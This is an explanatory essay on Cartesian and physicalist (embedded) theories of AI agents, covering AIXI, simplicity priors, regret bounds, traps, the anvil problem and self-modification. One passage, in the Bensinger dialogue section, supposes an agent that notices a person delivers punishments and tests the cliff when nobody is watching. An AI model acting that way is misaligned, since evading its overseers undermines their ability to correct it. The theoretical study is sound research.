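# Cartesian and physicalist theories of agents

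## Two pictures of an agent

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. People and chess programs are both agents in this sense. A Cartesian theory places the agent outside its environment, and the two affect each other only through the agent's actions and observations. A physicalist theory treats the agent as part of the world, subject to the same laws as everything else. Much of the standard theory of rational choice and of machine learning is Cartesian, often only implicitly. The physicalist alternative is newer, and its most developed version, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, dates from 2021.

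### Alexei and Emmy

The best-known statement of the contrast is in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI. Alexei, the first of its two characters, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so to him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He may not know which game he is playing, but he can hold every game it might be in his head, in full, and for any deterministic game he knows what each sequence of presses would produce. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can change him.

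Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve and has no screen or controller. Demski and Garrabrant trace her difficulties to four facts about her position.

Emmy's memory is only a fragment of her world, so she cannot hold an accurate and detailed model of it, whereas Alexei can store a complete model of his game. This undermines the usual account of learning from evidence. Bayesian reasoning starts with a large collection of possible worlds and discards or downgrades those that fit the evidence badly, but Emmy cannot store even one possible world that is right in every detail.

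Emmy is also made of the same kind of stuff as her surroundings. Alexei can treat himself as indivisible, but Emmy has parts that the world can damage and that she can rebuild, for better or worse. If she sets up a subsystem with its own aims while solving a problem, it may even start to work against her.

A video game has a fixed list of buttons, but Emmy's channels are harder to identify. Suppose the world contains two robots with the same source code and the same past experiences, so that whatever one decides, the other decides too. Should the first robot reason as though its decision controls one body or both? The answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent, which physics does not determine.

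Last, Emmy has to reason about herself, which complicates the idea of choosing. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants only money. Under a common decision rule, the agent works out the expected payoff given each action and takes the better one. But an agent that is part of the world it models may come to know its own behaviour. If it is certain that it will not take the five, then "I take the five" has probability zero, and calculating the expected payoff given that action means dividing zero by zero. Alexei doesn't have this problem, because his own next move is not one of the facts about the game.

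These four facts are connected. Emmy can improve herself because she has parts, and she lacks fixed channels because a world much bigger than she is has room for copies of her. Alexei is an idealisation, since a real player could spill a drink on the console, but for many purposes he is a harmless one. A chess program, for example, loses very little by ignoring the possibility that its opponent will pull out the plug.

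### Actions, histories, policies and regret

Both kinds of theory use the same few concepts, most of them from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning from reward. A toy example is enough to introduce them. A box has two levers, left and right, and a lamp that shows red or green after each pull.

At each step the agent performs one *action* from a fixed set A (here, pull left or pull right) and receives one *observation* from a fixed set O (red or green). The *history* is the whole sequence of actions and observations so far, such as left, red, right, green. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every history, or a function π: H → A, where H is the set of histories. The number of policies grows very fast with the length of the run because each policy must cover even histories that will never come up. In a run of three pulls, there is 1 possible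 history before the first pull, 4 before the second and 16 before the third, for a total of 21. With two possible actions for each history, there are 2²¹ policies, a little over two million.

The *environment* is whatever lies on the other side of the levers and the lamp. Formally, it is a function μ that takes a history and the agent's latest action and returns probabilities for the next observation. Unlike the everyday word, this definition ignores internal mechanism, so two boxes with different clockwork inside count as the same environment if their lamps respond with the same probabilities.

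A *hypothesis* is a candidate description that the agent considers. In a Cartesian theory, it has the same form as an environment, which is a rule for predicting observations from histories and actions. In a physicalist theory, a hypothesis describes the whole world, including the agent's own machinery. Most of the other differences between the two kinds of theory follow from this one.

The agent's *prior* is the probabilities it gives its hypotheses before it observes anything. Many theories base the prior on *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes the hypothesis in some fixed programming language. A simplicity prior favours short descriptions, and the standard version gives a hypothesis with an n-bit description a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves its starting weight. If one hypothesis about the box takes 10 bits and a rival takes 20, the shorter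 one starts out 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable. Ten observations that are each twice as likely under the rival would make the two equally probable, and a single observation that is impossible under the shorter one would eliminate it.

*Utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is. *Loss* is utility with the sign reversed, so it measures how bad the outcome is. In reinforcement learning, utility is usually a sum of rewards, such as one point for every green lamp. These rewards depend only on what the agent observes. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, Kosoy (2023) accepts agents with such rewards as one legitimate kind but finds this kind too narrow, because an agent may care about things it will never see.

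A policy π and an environment μ together determine the probability of each complete history. The expected utility V(π, μ) is the average utility of these histories, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that knew μ would choose the policy with the highest V. A Bayesian agent does not know μ, so it averages V over its hypotheses, weighted by its prior, and chooses the policy with the highest average.

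*Regret* is the price of not having known. It is the difference

max V(π′, μ) − V(π, μ),

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. Say that the left lever always gives green and the right lever always gives red, and that the run lasts 100 pulls. An agent that knew this would collect 100 points. One that tries the right lever once and then stays with the left collects 99, so its regret is 1, and the figure would still be 1 after a million pulls. An agent that tosses a coin each time expects 50 points and has a regret of 50, which doubles whenever the run doubles in length. The theory of learning therefore looks for agents whose regret grows more slowly than the length of the run. A regret bound is a proof that an agent's regret stays under some limit in every environment of a given class. The agent need not be able to calculate its own regret, since that would take knowledge of the true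 environment. Regret is a yardstick for the theorist.

All of these definitions start from the sets A and O. These sets are easy to specify for the box, because somebody built its levers and lamp. For Emmy, someone would first have to specify which physical events count as her actions and which as her observations.

### Where the names come from

René Descartes held that mind and body are distinct things that act on each other, and that the mind could exist without the body. Alexei relates to his game roughly as a Cartesian mind relates to matter, because the two are separate and interact only through a narrow channel. The name "Cartesian" refers only to this resemblance and implies nothing about consciousness. A Cartesian agent can be a few lines of code with no inner life, and an engineer who believes that the mind is just the brain can write one without contradicting that belief.

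Orseau and Ring (2012) made an early comparison with the philosophy of mind in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. They observed that previous formal work on intelligence computes the agent separately from its environment, and called this framework "reminiscent of dualism in the theory of mind". They placed their own proposal, in which the environment computes the agent, nearer to physicalism. They granted that the older framework had been quite successful as a working hypothesis, but worried that an agent may take very large risks if it does not recognise that something outside it could alter its memory or its computer.

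People around MIRI came to call the picture that separates the agent from its environment "Cartesian" and the alternative "naturalized". Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent could learn about a world that includes its own computations. In episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Kosoy credits the phrase to MIRI and describes the problem as finding a framework for AI with no fixed boundary between the AI and its environment. Kosoy also says that Orseau and Ring's proposal had problems, that they did not follow it up much, and that it "did not really take off".

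Demski and Garrabrant instead call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and agents like Emmy "embedded". Their formal model of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which maximises expected reward over all computable environments and is itself uncomputable. The label "dualistic" suits AIXI well, since an uncomputable agent is made of a more powerful sort of stuff than the computable worlds it reasons about.

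Two years later Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, set the usage that the more mathematical work now follows. What they call the "cartesian cybernetic framework" assumes that the universe divides crisply into agent and environment, and that the two interact only through actions and observations. ("Cybernetic" refers to the loop of signals between them.) They object to the first assumption because the division is not a well-defined property of the physical universe. They present their own theory, under the new name "physicalism", as a solution to MIRI's problem of naturalized induction.

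### Embedded, naturalized, physicalist

These three words have different meanings, though writers often use them interchangeably, which does little harm in casual discussion.

"Embedded" describes an agent's situation. *Embedded Agency*, an encyclopedia entry by Pace and Noosphere89 on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI alignment research), describes an embedded agent as one that is inside the world it is trying to affect and is made of parts that are not themselves agents. Every physical agent is embedded in this sense, whatever theory its designers had in mind. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner whose software models the room as a function from motor commands to sensor readings is an embedded agent with Cartesian hypotheses. It may clean well until something happens to it that those hypotheses cannot represent.

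An agent's reasoning is "naturalized" if the agent's own computations are among the processes it reasons about. The term began as the name of an open problem, and calling an agent naturalized does not explain how it reasons this way.

"Physicalist" is the narrowest of the three terms. A physicalist agent has hypotheses that describe the whole world and give the agent no special place in it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025), which revises Kosoy and Appel's theory, uses the word even more narrowly, for an agent that runs on that theory. Emmy is embedded by definition, but whether she is a physicalist agent depends on how she thinks. Demski and Garrabrant do not settle this, because their survey collects the obstacles to a theory of Emmy and does not offer one.

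Kosoy and Appel's physicalism takes computations as basic, whereas in the philosophy of mind the word usually means the doctrine that everything, minds included, is physical. Their hypotheses do include physical states, but one may describe the world in terms of particles and another in terms of fields, and the theory treats none of these descriptions as final. An operation called the bridge transform converts each of them into a belief about which computations the world runs. The agent's values attach to those computations. Kosoy and Appel take a "computationalist stance", on which physical processes matter because of the computations they carry out. Ogren describes the theory as a formal version of "computationalist metaphysics", the view that for a thing to exist is for a certain computation to run somewhere in the universe, in whatever way. On this view, it makes no difference whether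 a person's computation runs in a brain or a supercomputer.

In the philosophy of mind, the theory is probably closest to functionalism, which identifies mental states by the role they play and not by the material that plays it. The theory goes a good deal further, though, because it makes a claim about what exists at all. It does resemble ordinary physicalism in giving the observer no special position, but its later name, Formal Computational Realism, is less likely to mislead.

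Some people still defend the Cartesian picture, or at least use it. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as a foil, yet they write that looking at it makes them feel they really understand how Alexei works. Nobody can yet say the same of Emmy. Every agent that anyone has built or met is embedded in the world it acts on, which raises the question of why one would begin with a theory in which agents are not embedded.

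## The Cartesian framework in exact terms

The Cartesian theory is attractive partly because it defines its ideal agent in a single formula, which is precise enough for theorists to prove where the agent succeeds and fails.

### The interaction loop

In the formal version of the loop, the agent performs an action aₜ at step t and then receives an observation oₜ. Actions come from a finite set A and observations from a finite set O. Each observation includes the reward rₜ, a number usually between 0 and 1. Most papers list the reward separately, but including it in the observation is simpler. The history before step t is the sequence hₜ = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₜ₋₁oₜ₋₁.

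In this notation, the environment μ gives each observation a probability μ(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ), and the policy π gives the next action, aₜ = π(hₜ). Some authors also allow policies that choose actions at random. If π prescribes every action in a history, the probability of that history is the product of the probabilities of its observations. Otherwise it is zero. Suppose pulling a lever turns a lamp green with probability 0.9 and red otherwise, whatever has happened before. If the policy is always to pull the lever, the sequence green, green, red has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081.

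Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, applies these definitions to a robot. The robot's actions are its motor movements and the data packets it sends, and its observations are the data from its cameras and other sensors. Finite sets of actions and observations suit the robot because it takes in and sends out a finite amount of information per step. They also help to guarantee that a best policy exists. An endless sum of rewards can be infinite, so one either discounts rewards, giving later ones less and less weight, or counts them only up to some last step m. Stopping at m makes the formulas shorter.

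### Four assumptions

These definitions look innocent, but they bring in four assumptions that people usually run together under the word "Cartesian".

The boundary between agent and environment is sharp. The function μ takes the agent's actions as input and nothing else about the agent, so what happens inside the agent can affect the environment only through its actions. A computer violates this assumption if it warms the room while it calculates, or if a rival can read its code.

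The channels are fixed, meaning that A and O stay the same for the whole run, and the agent knows them from the start. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes AIXI's environment as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that works on tapes of symbols. One tape carries actions in, another carries observations and rewards out, and neither runs backwards. Fitting a robot with a new gripper halfway through its life would change the set A. A designer who foresaw the gripper could have included its commands in A from the start, with no effect until it was fitted, but designers can't do this for changes they don't foresee.

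Nothing in the environment can alter the policy π. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because its policy is "fixed and not overwritten". The agent can still learn, since π can give different actions as its history grows, but the function π stays the same even if the agent's body takes a blow that would change how a real machine works.

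Finally, the agent's hypotheses are about actions and observations. An astronomer's theory describes planets, whereas a Cartesian agent using the astronomer's telescope has a rule that predicts the next image from the earlier images and the telescope's movements.

These assumptions can fail separately. For example, a programmer could keep the boundary, the channels and the unalterable policy, but give the agent hypotheses about particles and a bridge rule that translates particles into pixels. All four assumptions are close to true for a program that plays chess or Go, and Leike attributes the framework's popularity in AI research to such cases. Leike also grants that real-world agents are embedded in their environment and computed by it, but uses the Cartesian model because decision theory for embedded agents was still underdeveloped.

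### A prior over all computable environments

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace the standard simplicity prior, the Solomonoff prior, to two old pieces of advice. Epicurus held that one should never discard a theory that is consistent with the observations, and Occam's razor favours the simplest theory. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff found a way to follow both. Every computable environment is a candidate, and simple ones get more weight. For an environment ν the weight is

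w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. The program runs on some fixed universal machine U, a computer that can imitate every other computer.

The weights must not add up to more than 1. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so if every string counted as a program, the programs of each length would have a total weight of 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. To prevent this, no program may be the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality is the theorem that the weights in any such code add up to at most 1. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111, whose weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to exactly 1.

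Averaging all the candidates with these weights gives a single environment called the mixture, ξ. Up to a constant factor, one can also calculate it directly from programs:

ξ(o₁…oₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p for which U(p, a₁…aₜ) begins with o₁…oₜ.

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and U(p, a₁…aₜ) is the output of the machine when it runs p with those actions as input. The double bar marks the actions as inputs that ξ does not predict. If someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of writing p is 2^(−ℓ(p)). So ξ is the chance that a random program outputs these observations when given these actions.

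### The AIXI formula

AIXI is the policy that does best in the mixture, which is how *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines it. Written out, its action at step t is

```
aₜ = argmax  Σ   max    Σ    …   max   Σ   (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(o₁…oₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)
       aₜ    oₜ  aₜ₊₁  oₜ₊₁      aₘ    oₘ
```

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last factor is the weight that the mixture gives to one complete run of observations, and the bracket before it is the total reward from now until the last step m. The agent controls its actions but not its observations, so each max picks the best action at one step, and each Σ adds up the results over the possible observations at one step. The two operations alternate because the agent chooses each later action after seeing the observations before it. The "argmax" at the far left returns the action that achieves the highest total, rather than the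 total itself.

The actions and observations before step t are the ones that occurred, so a program that would have produced a different past contributes nothing to ξ. This has the same effect as Bayes' rule, so there is no separate step for learning.

For example, an agent might consider two environments, one with a 3-bit description and one with a 5-bit description. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Action A gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, while action B gives 0 in the first and 5 in the second. (Dividing all rewards by 5 would put them between 0 and 1 without changing any decision.) The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for A and 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for B, so the agent should choose B, even though it assigns a probability of 0.8 to getting no reward from it.

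Now suppose a lamp lights up before the agent chooses. This had probability 0.9 in the first environment and 0.3 in the second. Multiplying the prior probabilities by these values gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Dividing each by their sum, 0.78, gives new probabilities of about 0.92 and 0.08. A is now worth about 0.92 and B about 0.38, so the agent should choose A.

The same numbers show why AIXI sometimes explores. The lamp lights with probability 0.78, in which case A is best, and stays dark with probability 0.22, in which case B is best and worth about 3.2. An agent that can wait for the lamp expects 0.72 from the first case and 0.70 from the second, or 1.42 in total, while an agent that must choose at once expects 1.0. It should therefore give up as much as 0.42 to see the lamp before choosing. The alternating sums and maxima do this calculation over every possible future.

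No computer can carry out AIXI's calculation in full, because the sum in ξ runs over infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce an answer. Leike proves the stronger result that even an endless series of improving guesses is not guaranteed to settle on AIXI's exact choices. The guesses can fail to settle when actions are nearly tied, but an agent avoids this problem if it accepts an action within a small margin of the best.

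### Optimal on average

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), treats AIXI as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence. AIXI is, almost by definition, the agent with the highest expected reward under its prior, though other agents can do better in particular environments. As *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out, a high average over possible universes does not guarantee a high reward in the universe the agent is in.

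Researchers have looked for stronger guarantees, with mixed results. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that every policy has this property. For any policy and any rival, some computable environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival forever after they first act differently, so no rival can do at least as well in every environment.

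A more useful result is that, while AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of how well that policy will do converges to the truth. But it may not learn the value of actions it never takes, and one of those might have been much better.

For simpler classes of environment there are proper regret bounds. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the next observation depends only on the latest observation and the latest action, so the latest observation serves as the state of the world. Leike cites a bound by Auer and colleagues for an algorithm that learns such environments. After t steps its regret is at most of the order of

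d · S · √(A · t),

leaving out constants and logarithms. S is the number of states and A here stands for the number of actions. The diameter d is the number of steps that a policy needs on average to get from one state to any other. A run four times as long only doubles the bound, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero. The bound depends on d being finite. If the agent can enter a state and never get back, d is infinite and the bound says nothing.

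In *REGAL*, Bartlett and Tewari (2012) extend such guarantees to "weakly communicating" MDPs. In these MDPs, some policy leads from any state to any other, except for states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does. Bartlett and Tewari hold that no such guarantee is possible for MDPs in general, because the agent may start in a state from which it cannot reach the best ones.

### Traps

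The class of all computable environments contains many in which a mistake is permanent, and two of them are enough to rule out a regret bound. In the first environment, if the agent's first action is α, it receives a reward of 0 at every later step, and if it is β, a reward of 1. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The agent can't tell which environment it is in before its first move, and its later moves don't affect the rewards.

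Over m steps, an agent that starts with α has a regret of m in the first environment and 0 in the second. For an agent that starts with β, these values are swapped. If the agent picks α with probability q, its expected regret is q·m in the first environment and (1 − q)·m in the second, and the larger of these is at least m/2. So every policy, randomized or not, has a regret that grows in proportion to m in at least one of the two environments. Both environments have short programs, and any class that contains them has no useful regret bound.

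No agent could do better, so this is not a flaw in AIXI. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* attributes the problem to the usual form of the guarantee, which compares a learner with an agent that knew the answer before its first move.

An alternative standard, asymptotic optimality, requires only that the agent's prospects eventually become as good as they can be from its situation at that point. Leike observes that an agent in a trap meets this standard, because all its actions are now equally bad. An agent that must become optimal in every environment even has to try all the traps, since any of them might lead to high reward.

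Other work restricts the environments or gives the agent help. Leike proves that if an agent can always recover most of what it loses through mistakes, and if the discounting is suitable, the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than the length of the run. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that one were real, and then draws again. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) allows traps but lets the agent occasionally hand a decision to an advisor. In the two-environment example, an advisor who knows the right first move would reduce the regret to zero. Kosoy's regret bound covers only MDPs with finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that the average regret of an agent that can ask for help goes to zero in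 a class of MDPs with irreversible moves.

Even without traps, an environment can be slow to learn if the agent has to guess a password. All these bounds also assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

### The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

The mixture can also grade other agents. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

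Υ(π) = sum of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ) over all computable environments μ.

V is the expected utility, as before, and Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. Each environment's rewards define the goal. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. A simple program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher. AIXI has the highest possible score, because Υ is the average that AIXI maximises.

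The measure rewards sensible choices, not luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. "Yes" wins the note and "no" loses it, until the thirteenth round, when he shoots anyone who says "yes". A dim player who has not noticed the pattern may survive by saying "no". Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, because nothing in the first twelve rounds suggested that he would shoot.

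Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that the score depends almost entirely on environments with descriptions of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A defender of Occam's razor could accept this, since the weights are meant to favour simple environments. The score's dependence on the universal machine U is harder to accept.

Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets the new machine simulate the old one. This does little harm to prediction, because the data correct a bad prior and so limit the number of extra errors. But an agent's data depend on its actions. If the prior makes an action look terrible, the agent may never take it and so never find out that the prior was wrong.

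Leike and Hutter turn this into a proof using what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy π, they build an environment that behaves identically to the ordinary mixture while the agent obeys π, but gives zero reward forever after a single departure. They then combine this environment with the ordinary mixture, giving it 1/ε times the mixture's weight, where ε is small. For ε = 0.1, the weights are about 0.91 and 0.09. While the agent obeys, both parts predict the same observations, so no evidence shifts these weights. On a scale where 1 is the best possible future, disobeying is worth at most 0.09, so the agent obeys as long as it expects obedience to be worth more than 0.1.

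The resulting AIXI is optimal under its own prior but can perform very badly by other standards. If it earns a point for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right, this AIXI will do worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses another machine, and that any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes close to the top score for some choice of machine.

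An obvious reply is that nobody would use such a machine. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call the choice of machine perhaps the most worrying problem with the measure, but they expected a simple and natural machine to give sensible results. They tested several agents on randomly sampled programs for one such machine, and the agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher. Small changes to the machine made no qualitative difference. This is decent evidence that the measure works for some machines, though it comes from only one family of machines.

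A definition of "natural" that excludes the bad cases is missing. One could require that the new machine and some reference machine can each imitate the other with a short program. The dogmatic machine easily passes half of this test, since with ε = 0.1 it needs only 4 extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. Someone must still choose the reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence but allow that it may still serve as a gold standard.

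## Agents that cannot represent their own damage or change

A computer running a close approximation of AIXI, or an imaginary computer of unlimited power running AIXI itself, would be a physical object that other objects could break.

### The anvil problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, named the problem after a robot that drops an anvil on its own computer to see what will happen. Each of AIXI's hypotheses takes the agent's actions as input, and AIXI assumes that its own policy will supply those actions until the last step, which is why its formula has a "max" for every later action. But an anvil that hits the computer ends or changes that policy, so none of AIXI's hypotheses describes this event correctly. In all of them, the anvil affects only what the agent observes, and the agent goes on choosing actions as well as before.

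AIXI would not necessarily drop the anvil. Its choice depends on what it expects to observe afterwards, which Bensinger admits is hard to say in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014). An agent that has always been in a laboratory would probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. One that has noticed grit on its camera lens might expect a clearer view without the camera.

Heat can cause a subtler fault. AIXI's next action is π(hₜ), where hₜ is the history that actually occurred. If heat flips a bit in the robot's memory, so that its record of a red lamp becomes a record of a green one, the robot applies its policy to a history that never happened. AIXI has no hypothesis for this either. It can be unsure what it will observe next, but it always treats its record of the past as accurate.

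Deliberate changes raise the same difficulty. Suppose a robot will choose between two levers 100 times, and it knows which one gives 1 point per pull and which gives nothing. A switch on its back gives 2 points immediately but makes its computer choose at random from then on. Flipping the switch yields 2 + 50 = 52 points on average, and leaving it alone yields 100. An agent that assumes that its policy will survive calculates 2 + 100 = 102 and flips the switch. It also sees no benefit in a better computer, because it already assumes that it will make the best possible use of its information.

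AIXI has a substitute for the missing hypothesis, in which the switch scrambles the levers and leaves the policy alone. The rewards are the same, so an agent that believed this would correctly value the switch at 52 points. Much of the debate is about how good such substitutes are and whether AIXI would come to believe them in time.

Cartesian theories are no use when the agent's code itself matters. In an example by Nate Soares of MIRI, a second robot reads the first robot's code and gives up a valuable item only if that code is the shortest program that never acts. AIXI can choose not to act, but it gets nothing because its code is still AIXI's. The agent could be set up so that its actions edit its code, but Soares observes in *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* (2014) that it would then no longer be AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI that considers only programs up to a certain length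 and running time. A reader replied that it would still be AIXItl for the first step, but expected it to replace itself with something useless because it would start without a good model of self-modification.

### Bensinger's case that experience does not help

*The Problem with AIXI* answers the objection that AIXI is a superb learner and so would learn about its own hardware as it learns about everything else. In this mock dialogue, Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, proposes ways to teach it about its hardware, and Bensinger explains why they fall short.

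Xia suggests a sensor that scans the agent's own memory. AIXI could then learn to predict the sensor's readings, but it would treat them like any other observations. It would still assume that its future actions will come from updating correctly on its present memories, because that assumption is part of the AIXI formula.

Xia also suggests punishing the agent a little whenever it goes near a cliff or lifts an anvil. AIXI generalises very well, so it should soon avoid similar dangers. Bensinger answers that this teaches it to predict what its programmers think is dangerous, which doesn't help with hazards they don't recognise. Small punishments near the edge also don't rule out a large reward at the bottom. And if the agent notices that a person delivers the punishments by pressing a button, it may test what happens at the cliff when nobody is there.

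Bensinger then argues in the dialogue that AIXI would never strongly expect its observations to end, because a program that reproduces the agent's past and then halts is longer than one that reproduces it and continues. Xia points out that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor should consider 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Bensinger replies that a robot's observations up to the edge of a cliff do not look like a countdown. He compares the end of all observation to "PINEAPPLE" appearing as the next term for an agent that has only ever seen numbers.

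The argument from length is weaker than it looks. If the halting rule adds 10 bits, the halting program still has 1/1,024 of the other program's weight. For an agent that expects 100,000 more points, a chance of about one in a thousand of losing them all is an expected loss of roughly 98 points, which is more than it would gain from most experiments. However, a rule under which the world ends when the agent makes toast adds about as many bits. Bensinger similarly argues that someone who keeps getting burned while making toast has little reason to think that the next attempt will end the universe. AIXI's prior therefore assigns some probability to the anvil ending the world, but about as much to the toaster doing so, and AIXI needs evidence to tell them apart.

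People can infer what an anvil would do to them because they have seen others die and know that their own bodies are similar. Bensinger doubts that AIXI can make this inference, because its hypotheses do not include AIXI itself and it has no way to count itself as one of the agents it observes. The same goes for AIXItl, which tests programs of up to l bits for t steps each. This takes about t·2^l steps per turn, so AIXItl needs too much computation to be one of those programs. Bensinger says the criticism is very wrong if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually reaches one.

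### Death as missing probability

The standard definition of AIXI already includes programs that stop producing observations, although Xia presents them in the dialogue as an addition to its hypotheses. The probabilities AIXI assigns to the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. If AIXI gives green a probability of 0.6 and red 0.3, and no other observations are possible, it expects to die with probability 0.1.

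They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state where every later reward is 0. The agent's attitude to death therefore depends on the scale of its rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, nothing is worse than death. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes death at least as good as any other outcome, and an agent that knows its environment will then take any action that is certain to kill it. With ordinary probabilities, which add up to 1, this subtraction would not change what the agent does.

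Learning makes the problem worse, because each step the agent survives lowers its estimate of its risk of death. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 at each step, and a rival hypothesis differs only in having no such risk. Each time the agent survives, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis against the safe one by 0.9. After 20 steps the odds are 12% of what they were, and after 44 steps about 1%. Only the agent's death could count in favour of the risky hypothesis, and the agent cannot learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, on the path it actually takes, goes to zero in the long run whatever the true risk.

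According to Martin and colleagues, AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it cannot die. If it never jumps off a cliff, for example, it gets no evidence against the hypothesis that jumping is fatal, and may go on believing it.

These theorems show that AIXI can represent the end of its observations. They give no reason to expect AIXI to learn that anvils can cause this end, and they do not cover a computer that keeps running with a damaged memory or a different policy.

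### Irreversible mistakes and home-made self-models

Some critics think the anvil example is a distraction. Any learner can destroy itself before it finds out what is dangerous, and learning theorists already study such cases, which they call traps. A parent commenting on *The Problem with AIXI* wrote that children make this kind of mistake and survive because their parents watch them. Bensinger agreed that a naturalized agent would also need good data.

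An agent can have ample evidence about a trap and still be unable to apply it to itself, which is a separate problem from lacking the evidence. Suppose an agent has watched anvils crush a hundred robots built like itself, all of which stopped moving for good. A person with this evidence would know enough to keep away from anvils. AIXI has the same images, but its own observations continued every time, and it has no hypothesis in which it is a robot of this kind. The critics are right about agents without such evidence, which are in danger whatever theory they run on.

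Other critics reply that AIXI could apply the evidence indirectly. Its hypotheses include programs that simulate a whole world with a robot in it and take AIXI's observations from the robot's camera. By experimenting, AIXI could learn that its actions work only through the robot's motors, and that a broken motor does nothing. It could then predict, without needing the concept of death, that after the anvil falls its camera will show black, its rewards will stay at zero and its choices will make no difference.

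A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* described a case that supports this reply. An agent runs on several machines in different places that share their data. Whenever one is destroyed, the agent can no longer see or act there. The agent would probably not be careless about losing them all, because "destroyed machines stop working" is a shorter rule than "destroyed machines stop working, except for the last one", so a simplicity prior favours the correct conclusion. This is evidence against the claim that AIXI could never learn anything about its own destruction from experience.

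Changes to the agent's reasoning are harder to learn about this way. AIXI can consider a hypothesis in which, from some moment on, the world responds to a successor program's actions instead of AIXI's. But AIXI is uncomputable, so the successor in any such hypothesis is at best an approximation of AIXI. The agent also has to decide on the modification before it can observe anything that happens afterwards. Small, reversible changes could supply some of these observations, as long as the changes don't also erase the agent's memory of the test.

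### What Wyeth and Hutter proved

For years the claim that AIXI fails as an embedded agent rested on arguments like these. According to a note on the work, Wyeth could not find a solid formal proof of the claim, so Wyeth and Hutter looked for one. They examined joint AIXI, an agent that makes AIXI part of its world in the most direct way. People had usually assumed that it would fail, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail.

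Joint AIXI's universal mixture covers the whole sequence a₁o₁a₂o₂…, so its hypotheses must predict the agent's actions as well as its observations, unlike those in AIXI's ordinary mixture ξ. To evaluate an action, joint AIXI plans ahead using the probability of each observation given the history and that action.

As a result, the agent's own choices become evidence about which hypothesis is true. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable, and one assigns probability 0.9 to the agent pulling the left lever, while the other assigns 0.1. When joint AIXI considers pulling left, the probabilities of the hypotheses become 0.9 and 0.1, whereas ordinary AIXI would leave them equal. If the first hypothesis also predicts higher rewards whichever lever the agent pulls, joint AIXI overestimates the value of pulling left. Wyeth and Hutter describe this reasoning as a kind of evidential decision theory,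 in which an agent prefers the action that would be the best news.

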